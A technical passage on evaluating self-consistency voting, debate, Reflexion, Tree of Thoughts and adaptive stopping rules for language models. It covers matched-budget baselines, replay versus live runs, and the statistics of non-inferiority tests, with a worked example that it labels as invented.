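With one model and one prompt, a sample count is good evidence that a stopping rule drew fewer complete answers than a fixed vote. It is weaker evidence that the rule saved tokens or money, because researchers also need the lengths of the prompts and answers to calculate those savings. To support a claim about speed, they need timings from a system that launches samples the way users would.

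None of these measurements shows that a method's scorer, search or stopping rule is worth having. In RASC's prompt test, for example, a plain vote over five samples would have saved just as many samples. Researchers need to compare each method with plain self-consistency at the same average compute, which is called a matched-budget baseline.

Wang, Jain and colleagues made this comparison for several strategies in 2024, mostly with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They gave each strategy at most 20 calls or 10,000 tokens per question. For self-consistency, that meant 20 samples. In multi-agent debate, six copies of the model answered over three rounds and read each other's answers between rounds. Reflexion had the model criticise its answer and try again, up to ten times. They also tested least-to-most prompting, Plan-and-Solve (which asks for a plan first) and progressive hints (which feed earlier answers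 back to the model).

The test used 100 questions each from GSM8K, MATH, TheoremQA (university-level maths), CSQA (commonsense questions) and HotpotQA. At equal budgets, self-consistency matched or beat most of the other strategies. The first round of debate is identical to drawing six independent samples, and accuracy rose equally fast up to that point. In later rounds, the copies' answers became less varied and the gains slowed, while each copy's input kept growing.

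The exception was HotpotQA, where Plan-and-Solve with voting did better than chain of thought with voting. Both used voting, so the difference was in the prompt. In further tests with other models, the best prompt to use with voting also varied by model and dataset. At equal budgets, then, the evidence supported voting more consistently than it supported any one prompting style.

The other exception was the Game of 24, a puzzle about combining four numbers to make 24. Tree of Thoughts has the model propose partial solutions, rate them and continue with the best. With GPT-4, its top answer solved 74% of the puzzles, compared with 17% for a vote over 100 chain-of-thought samples. More samples would not have closed the gap, because the vote's accuracy had levelled off early.

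Wang, Jain and colleagues report that, with GPT-3.5, plain sampling did much better than Tree of Thoughts. Their detailed results support this only if a puzzle counts as solved when at least one of the solutions is right. By that measure, plain sampling solved 46% of the puzzles and Tree of Thoughts solved 35%. When only the top answer counted, Tree of Thoughts solved 25% and plain sampling solved 4%.

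The search was also expensive, mainly because of the ratings. With GPT-4 both proposing and rating the steps, the search solved 76 of 100 puzzles and cost $159.87 at 2023 prices. When GPT-3.5 did the rating instead, the search solved 72 for $33.53, a saving that a count of complete answers would not show.

### Later tests of the same question

The 2024 experiment used 100 questions per dataset and reported no confidence intervals, so many of the differences it found could have been due to chance. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (Mirzaei, 2026) repeated the comparison with 150 questions each from GSM8K and MATH-500, using Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters.

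To build the baseline, Mirzaei generated 16 answers to every question and repeatedly drew smaller sets from them at random. This gave the accuracy and average number of generated tokens for votes of different sizes. When a method's average token count fell between those of two vote sizes, Mirzaei interpolated linearly between their accuracies. Accuracy rises more slowly as votes are added, so linear interpolation slightly understates the baseline, which favours the method under test.

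Whether debate appears to help the 3B model on GSM8K depends on the baseline. Debate scored 86.7%, compared with 83.3% for a single chain of thought, but it generated nine times as many tokens. A plain vote with the same token budget as debate scored 89.0%, though its 2.3-point lead over debate could be due to chance.

In 36 comparisons of this kind, no method was significantly better than the vote. In ten, the method was significantly worse after correcting for testing several methods on each model and dataset, and two of these results remained significant after a stricter correction across all 36. The other 26 were inconclusive, since the test could typically detect only differences of at least five or six points. Mirzaei tested only small models from 2024 and did not test least-to-most prompting.

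A method can also look very efficient in a table of token counts because it has stopped working. On the 1.5B model, Reflexion marked its first answer correct on every question and never tried again, so it amounted to a single chain of thought and generated about as many tokens as one.

Three other recent experiments had results mostly consistent with Mirzaei's. *Rethinking Inference-Time Scaling* (2025) found that majority voting did better than best-of-N selection and repeated revision on MATH, AIME and GPQA, whether or not the models were trained to reason. *Think More or Read More?* (2026) compared voting with debate at 980 matched budgets. Voting did at least as well at 93% of them, and debate was significantly ahead at only 0.5%. The gap was widest at small budgets, where reading other agents' answers used up more of the tokens available for reasoning, and it almost disappeared at large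 ones.

*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) reports that single agents match or beat groups of agents on questions that combine several facts. The comparison equalised the tokens used for intermediate reasoning but did not count prompt tokens. That probably favours the groups, whose members have to read each other's messages, so the result would be stronger if prompt tokens were counted.

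Some evidence points the other way. In *Increasing the Thinking Budget is Not All You Need*, Iacobacci, Qian and colleagues (2025) had a model read its own attempts and combine them into a final answer. With Qwen3-8B on AIME 2024 and 24,000 reasoning tokens, this method scored 80.0%, while a vote over three answers scored 63.3%. The difference is five questions out of 30. Even if the vote got no question right that the other method missed, chance would produce a split that uneven about 6% of the time. The results for two other models were mixed. A vote over three answers is also a weak baseline, because it has no majority when all three differ.

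### Stored answers and live runs

Running every method from scratch takes a lot of compute, so researchers often generate a large set of answers once and apply several rules to it. Hariri and colleagues distinguish this replay from live runs, in which each method generates its own answers, computes its own scores and determines when to stop.

Replay is the better way to compare rules for choosing an answer, because every rule receives the same candidates. Mirzaei used it to compare two such rules on the same eight answers. With the 3B model on MATH-500, asking the model to pick the best answer gave 52.0% accuracy, and counting votes gave 69.3%. With the 7B model, the difference was only 1.3 points, which could be chance.

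A replay's result also depends on which answers were stored. Votes of about the same size from Mirzaei's separate pool of 16 answers averaged 66.1% on the same questions, about three points lower than the vote over the stored eight. A fresh set of eight could therefore give a noticeably different score, even though the comparison between the two rules was fair.

Hariri and colleagues warn that comparing rules on a completed set can't establish what early stopping saves, because all the answers have already been generated. Discarding some of them afterwards may change the final answer but saves no tokens. However, if a rule that uses only independent answers is replayed on the stored answers in order, ignoring everything after its stopping point, the number it uses is a fair estimate of the number it would draw live. The replay still can't show how long users would wait, or what would happen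 with a method that changes how the model generates its answers.

Only a live run measures accuracy, cost and waiting time for the whole method as people would use it. But its results are harder to explain, because one method might do better due to its stopping rule, its way of choosing an answer, or a lucky set of samples.

The replay by Hariri and colleagues also shows that sample count does little to determine accuracy. The table compares ways of choosing among the 80 stored answers to each problem from their strongest model, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507.

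| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| One answer | 75.56% |
| At least one of 80 answers is correct | 91.67% |
| Vote over 80 | 78.33% |
| Answer with the highest total log probability | 77.50% |
| Answer with the highest mean log probability per token | 65.83% |

The model found a correct answer to 110 of the 120 problems (91.67%), but the vote returned a correct answer for only 94. No method of choosing among these answers could score higher than 91.67%, and a user who doesn't know which answers are correct can't count on reaching that score.

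Choosing the answer with the highest mean token probability reduced accuracy by almost ten points as the number of answers grew from one to 80. As with trained scorers, a larger set is more likely to include a wrong answer that scores too high. The vote and this rule used the same 80 samples, yet their accuracies differ by 12.5 points.

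## How to design and analyse a robustness test

A stopping method can keep its accuracy but lose its compute savings, or the reverse, so a robustness test has to measure both under every prompt and on every dataset the claim covers. For a method with a trained scorer, a complete test might use three prompting styles, five wordings of each, and two datasets, which makes 30 combinations of prompt and dataset, or cells. One dataset is familiar, made of new questions from the source of the scorer's training data, and the other is unseen.

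In every cell, the researchers run five procedures on the same questions: one sampled answer, a vote over 40 answers, a matched-budget vote, an untrained stopping rule such as Adaptive-Consistency, and the method under test.

| Comparison | What it isolates |
|---|---|
| Full vote minus one answer | The gain that voting offers in this cell |
| Method minus one answer | The gain that the method delivers |
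| Method minus full vote | The accuracy lost by stopping early |
| Method minus matched-budget vote | The benefit over spending the same computation evenly |
| Method minus untrained rule | What the trained scorer adds to counting answers |

Crossing the prompts with the datasets can expose a method that fails only when both change.

If the method draws its answers independently, all five procedures can share 40 stored answers per question. Their average accuracy also estimates single-answer accuracy far more precisely than one draw would. With 2,000 questions per dataset, the whole test needs 2.4 million answers.

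A stopping rule's result depends on the order in which it reads the stored answers. *Risk-Controlled Selective LLM Answering by Pricing Label-Free Checks* (2026) therefore averages over 1,000 random orders of each question's eight answers, and *Funnel of Thoughts* (2026) uses ten orders. Reordering doesn't remove the random variation in which answers were stored.

Researchers can't choose the size of the matched-budget vote beforehand because, as *Uncertainty-Aware Budget Allocation for Adaptive Test-Time Reasoning* (2026) points out, the total compute a stopping rule uses depends on how many questions it stops early on. They can still decide beforehand how to calculate that size. If the method averages 6.4 answers per question, for example, the baseline draws seven answers on a random 40% of the questions and six on the rest.

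### Separating examples from instructions

The usual three styles differ in both their instructions and their worked examples. A fourth prompt makes it possible to separate the two.

| Instruction | No examples | Two worked examples |
|---|---|---|
| Reason step by step | Zero-shot | Few-shot |
| Split into sub-questions | Added prompt | Least-to-most |

Comparing prompts within a row shows the effect of the examples, and comparing them within a column shows the effect of decomposition. The two prompts in the right column should use the same two problems and solutions, and only the least-to-most prompt should add sub-questions.

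Examples also show the model what an answer should look like. Kojima and colleagues found that examples from a multiple-choice commonsense dataset helped a lot on multiple-choice maths but much less on maths with numerical answers. When *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Cheng, Pan and colleagues, 2025) replaced half of the tokens in the examples with "XXX", Qwen2.5-72B remained about as accurate. If prompts specify the answer format in different ways, a comparison of prompting styles may mostly measure the effect of formatting.

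The same care applies to wordings within a style. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) requires variants of a prompt to have the same task, inserted content, answer format, level of reasoning and scoring.

### Answers that the parser can't read

Cheng and colleagues found that common evaluation software for GSM8K took the last number in the model's output as its answer, while their zero-shot prompt asked for the answer in a box. The software therefore marked many correct zero-shot answers wrong, which made worked examples look useful. When they scored the boxed number under every prompt, the examples helped most of the stronger models little or not at all.

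Scoring can have an even larger effect. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models with 12 prompt templates. With Gemma 2 on ARC-Challenge, the standard deviation of accuracy across templates was 28 points under conventional scoring and 0.5 points when another model judged the written answers. The conventional scoring compared the probabilities of the answer options without using a written answer, so the gap wasn't purely a parsing problem. On MATH, where the parser recognised equivalent expressions, accuracy was about as stable with the parser as with the judge.

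The prompt can affect results on individual questions even when the average is stable. When people graded answers to 50 GPQA questions, the model was consistently right or consistently wrong across all 12 templates on only 52% of them.

Unreadable answers can also inflate the gain from voting. Suppose a model is right 70% of the time but the parser can't read one in ten of its correct answers. Measured single-answer accuracy is then 63%. A vote that ignores unreadable answers may lose no accuracy, in which case its measured gain is seven points too large. Researchers should report the share of unreadable answers in every cell and check a sample by hand. Hariri and colleagues add that the protocol needs a rule for questions with no readable answer, and that strict extraction can count a refusal as an error.

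### What to decide before the test

Researchers should fix the prompts, parser, tie-breaking rule, thresholds and main comparisons before anyone sees results on the unseen set. Thresholds are the most tempting to adjust. Suppose researchers try 20 equally good thresholds, each with an independent error of about one point in its measured accuracy. The best of the 20 will look about 1.9 points better than it is. Neighbouring thresholds give similar results, so the real bias would be smaller, but it could still hide a loss that matters. Tuning on the set would also mean that it no longer tests the method on unseen data.

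The non-inferiority margin, *m*, is the largest acceptable loss. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) uses two points because that was the smallest difference its comparisons on 2,000 items could resolve, and recommends a smaller margin where mistakes are more serious. For a stopping method, it makes more sense to base the margin on the gain from voting. Two points is a quarter of an eight-point gain but two thirds of a three-point gain. A method could lose most of the smaller gain and still pass, so the test must also compare the method with a single answer.

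If researchers set the margin from data, *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (2026) recommends using a separate part of the data. It also helps to show how much the choice of margin affects the results. *Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* (2026) compared compressed coding models on 542 tasks with a margin of three points, and reports that any margin from 2.6 to 3.1 points would have given the same verdicts.

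### How many questions the test needs

For each question, let *D* be 1 if only the method is right, −1 if only the full vote is right, and 0 otherwise. The average of *D* over *n* questions is the method's accuracy minus the full vote's. If the two are equally accurate but exactly one of them is right on a share *d* of the questions, *D* has mean 0 and variance *d*, and its average has a standard error of √(*d*/*n*).

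The method passes if the lower end of the 95% interval, which is the observed difference minus 1.96 standard errors, is above −*m*. A method that truly loses *m* points would pass 2.5% of the time, so this is a one-sided test at the 2.5% level.

An equally accurate method should have a good chance of passing, and researchers usually aim for 80%, called the power of the test. To pass, the observed difference must exceed −*m* plus 1.96 standard errors. A normally distributed result has an 80% chance of exceeding a point 0.84 standard errors below its mean, which here is zero. Setting the two points equal gives

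*m* = (1.96 + 0.84) × √(*d*/*n*), so *n* = 7.84 × *d*/*m*².

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) derives a formula of the same form for detecting a difference between two models. The table's values apply when the procedures differ in correctness on 10% of the questions.

| Questions | Smallest margin with 80% power |
|---|---|
| 100 | 8.9 points |
| 1,319 (GSM8K) | 2.4 points |
| 1,960 | 2.0 points |
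| 2,780 (StrategyQA) | 1.7 points |
| 7,840 | 1.0 point |

With 100 questions, the margin would have to be larger than the entire gain from voting that Wan and colleagues measured on maths. The table also assumes that the method is as accurate as the full vote. If it is half a point worse, a two-point margin leaves 1.5 points to spare, and the test needs about 3,480 questions.

The share *d* has to come from a pilot on familiar data or from earlier results. It can be large between two prompts. Cheng and colleagues report that Llama 3.1 8B got 92 GSM8K questions wrong only with the zero-shot prompt and 91 wrong only with eight examples, together 14% of the benchmark. The share can be under 1% between a cautious stopping rule and the full vote, judging by how often the two gave the same answer in Li and colleagues' StrategyQA test.

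When *d* is 1%, the formula gives a sample size of only about 200 questions for a two-point margin. The procedures would then differ on about two questions, too few for the normal approximation. If they don't differ on any of 100 questions, the standard error is zero and the method passes whatever the margin, even though a method that loses 3% of questions and wins none would produce this result about one time in twenty.

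In simulations for *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) found that with 100 questions, the usual 95% interval for a single accuracy contained the true value 92.5% of the time. Intervals for paired differences were also too narrow on small test sets. They recommend a Bayesian interval for paired comparisons and, for a single accuracy, the Wilson interval, which allows for small samples.

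### Whether two gains are equal

To test whether the gain from voting is equal under both prompts, researchers calculate a difference of differences. For each question, they subtract the correctness of a single answer from the correctness of the voted answer under each prompt, then subtract one prompt's result from the other's.

A robustness test should estimate the difference between the gains under two prompts, rather than check whether each gain is significant on its own. Suppose the gain is 2.0 points under one prompt and 1.0 under the other, and each 95% interval extends 1.5 points either way. Only the first gain is significantly above zero. But if the two errors are independent, the difference between the gains is 1.0 point, with a 95% interval that extends 2.1 points either way, so the data don't show that the gain depends on the prompt.

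To show that two gains are equal to within a margin *m*, the whole confidence interval for their difference must lie between −*m* and *m*. Because the interval could miss on either side, the normal quantile for 80% power rises from 0.84 to 1.28, which raises the multiplier in the sample-size formula from 7.84 to about 10.5. The variance also rises, to about 0.4 if the vote and a single answer differ in correctness on 20% of the questions under each prompt and the two gains are uncorrelated. A two-point margin then needs about 10,500 questions.

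Using the average of all 40 answers as the single-answer score greatly reduces the number of questions needed. Suppose the 20% comes from half of the questions, where a single answer differs in correctness from the vote 40% of the time. Averaging then lowers the variance of each gain from about 0.20 to 0.5 × 0.4², or 0.08. The test now needs about 4,200 questions, or about 2,900 if the gains under the two prompts correlate at 0.3.

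Whether two gains are equal also depends on the scale. Raising accuracy from 70% to 78% and from 90% to 92.7% both remove about 27% of the errors, but the first gain is about three times as large in percentage points. A prompt that raises single-answer accuracy leaves fewer errors for voting to correct, so the gain in points can shrink even if voting removes the same share of errors. Researchers should therefore choose the scale before running the test.

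### Wordings, repeated runs and related questions

Adding questions makes the estimated gain for a particular wording more precise, but it doesn't show whether the gain holds for other wordings. When estimating the average gain across wordings, the sample size is the number of wordings tested. Suppose the gain varies between wordings with a standard deviation of two points. With three wordings, the 95% interval for the average gain extends 5.0 points either way, partly because three values give a poor estimate of the spread. With ten wordings, it extends 1.4 points. Hua and colleagues found that testing 12 templates on ARC-Challenge led to much the same conclusions about prompt sensitivity as testing more than 100.

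Researchers can treat different wordings of one prompting style as a sample of the many ways to write it. But zero-shot, few-shot and least-to-most prompting are chosen styles, not a random sample of all styles, so a method that passes the test under all three may still fail under a fourth.

Repeated runs measure only the variation from sampling new answers, not from choosing new questions. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates the two, and *Brittlebench* (2026) adds the prompt as another source of variation.

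Averaging over runs can make a comparison much more sensitive. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang estimates that two typical models with accuracies near 50% must differ by 11 points for an unpaired comparison to detect the difference. Pairing the models' results by question lowers this to eight points, and also averaging many answers per question lowers it to between two and four. Miller shows that if a model's chances of answering each question correctly are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, a second answer per question reduces the variance of its score by a third, but unlimited answers reduce it by only two thirds. A vote over 40 samples already averages out much of this noise, so repeating the vote mainly helps on questions where it is close.

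Related questions also give less information than independent ones. Miller found that allowing for shared passages tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test with several questions per passage. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026), scores on 100 maths problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when ten templates supplied ten problems each.

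The usual correction multiplies the required number of questions by 1 + (*k* − 1)ρ. This is the same factor as for several answers to one question, but *k* is now the number of questions per group. For a non-inferiority test, ρ is the within-group correlation of the differences *D*, which may be much lower than that of the accuracies. With groups of ten and a ρ of 0.1, the requirement rises from 1,960 questions to about 3,720. The correction is unreliable when there are few groups. When Qiu resampled whole templates from a test that had only ten, the 95% intervals contained the true score 85% of the time. For the same reason, an unseen set of ten BIG-bench tasks would be weak evidence about performance on an eleventh.

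Answers to one question under several prompts are related too, so 1,000 questions under three prompts don't count as 3,000 independent observations. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) gives a non-inferiority test for grouped data. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) extends Miller's paired and grouped comparisons to more than two systems.

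### Testing several cells at once

Three styles and two datasets make six cells, before counting the extra wordings. To claim that a method matches the full vote in all six, researchers need it to pass the test in every cell. They don't need to correct for multiple testing, because a single failure defeats the claim. However, requiring every test to pass lowers the power. If each test has an 80% chance of passing an equally accurate method and the results are independent, the method passes all six only 26% of the time. Raising the chance of passing all six to 80% requires about 3,520 questions per cell instead of 1,960.

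If the researchers instead report whichever cells passed, they do need a correction, because any of the six tests could pass by chance. Holm's method multiplies the smallest *p*-value by six, the next by five, and so on, and stops at the first one that is no longer significant. In *Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task*, two model sizes had a Holm-corrected *p*-value of 0.051 for non-inferiority, just above the 5% level. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, reanalysed a ranking of nine models on MMLU and found that three of the eight gaps between adjacent models were not significant after correction for all 36 pairs.

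### An invented example

All the results below are invented. Researchers test a stopping method with a trained scorer on 2,000 independent questions from each dataset, using a margin of two points. The first table gives accuracy for the main wording of each style, chosen in advance, and the average number of answers drawn by each of the two stopping rules.

| Dataset and style | One answer | Full vote | Matched-budget vote | Untrained rule | Method |
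|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, zero-shot | 70.0% | 78.0% | 76.5% | 77.8% (8.2) | 77.9% (6.0) |
| Familiar, few-shot | 74.0% | 80.0% | 78.9% | 79.9% (7.8) | 80.1% (5.8) |
| Familiar, least-to-most | 75.0% | 80.5% | 79.2% | 80.3% (7.4) | 80.2% (5.7) |
| Unseen, zero-shot | 62.0% | 66.0% | 65.2% | 65.9% (9.5) | 65.6% (6.2) |
| Unseen, few-shot | 63.0% | 66.5% | 65.8% | 66.4% (9.0) | 65.7% (6.1) |
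| Unseen, least-to-most | 63.0% | 66.0% | 65.0% | 65.8% (9.1) | 63.9% (5.2) |

The method gains between 2.7 and 7.9 points over a single answer in the first five cells. If the difference has a variance of 0.10 per question, each confidence interval extends 1.4 points either way, and all five gains remain significant after Holm's correction. In the last cell, the gain is 0.9 points, with an interval from −0.5 to 2.3, so an improvement is unproven there.

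**Equality with the full vote.** The second table counts the questions on which only one of the two procedures was right.

| Dataset and style | Only method right | Only full vote right | Difference in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, zero-shot | 49 | 51 | −0.1 | −1.1 to +0.9 |
| Familiar, few-shot | 46 | 44 | +0.1 | −0.8 to +1.0 |
| Familiar, least-to-most | 47 | 53 | −0.3 | −1.3 to +0.7 |
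| Unseen, zero-shot | 71 | 79 | −0.4 | −1.6 to +0.8 |
| Unseen, few-shot | 92 | 108 | −0.8 | −2.2 to +0.6 |
| Unseen, least-to-most | 84 | 126 | −2.1 | −3.5 to −0.7 |

The method is non-inferior in the first four cells, even after Holm's correction. With few-shot prompting on the unseen set, the result is inconclusive because the interval includes both zero and a loss of more than two points. With least-to-most prompting on the unseen set, the method is clearly worse than the full vote, and the loss may exceed the margin.

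The other wordings are a further check on the cells that passed. For example, if the five zero-shot wordings on the unseen set give differences of −0.4, +0.2, −0.1, −0.6 and −1.1 points, their average is −0.4, with a standard error of 0.22 from the choice of wording. Adding this to the variation from the choice of questions puts the lower limit at about −1.7 points, so the cell still passes.

The method draws about 34 fewer answers than the full vote in every cell, and between 1.7 and 3.9 fewer than the untrained rule. If the difference from the untrained rule has a standard deviation of six answers per question, the interval around each estimate of that difference extends only about 0.3 answers either way. The largest saving comes in the last cell, where the method also loses the most accuracy. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* counts a saving as an efficiency gain only if the outcome is also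 non-inferior, and by that definition the method has shown an efficiency gain in four of the six cells.

Whether the gains are equal across prompts is a separate question. On the familiar set, the full vote gains 8.0 points with the zero-shot prompt and 5.5 with least-to-most. The difference is 2.5 points, give or take 1.5, using the variance of 0.08 and the correlation of 0.3 from the earlier calculation, so the gains are not equal. On the unseen set, the difference is 1.0 point, give or take 1.5, which is too imprecise to show either that the gains differ or that they are within two points of each other.

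Averaged over the three styles, the method beats the matched-budget vote by 1.2 points on the familiar set and trails it by about 0.3 on the unseen set. If the two procedures differ in correctness on 8% of the questions, and those differences correlate at 0.3 between styles, the interval around each average is ±0.9 points. The method is therefore better than the matched-budget vote on familiar questions but shows no sign of an advantage on unseen ones. For new kinds of question, the untrained rule would be the safer choice, since it stays within 0.2 points of the full vote in every cell and draws at most 9.5 answers.
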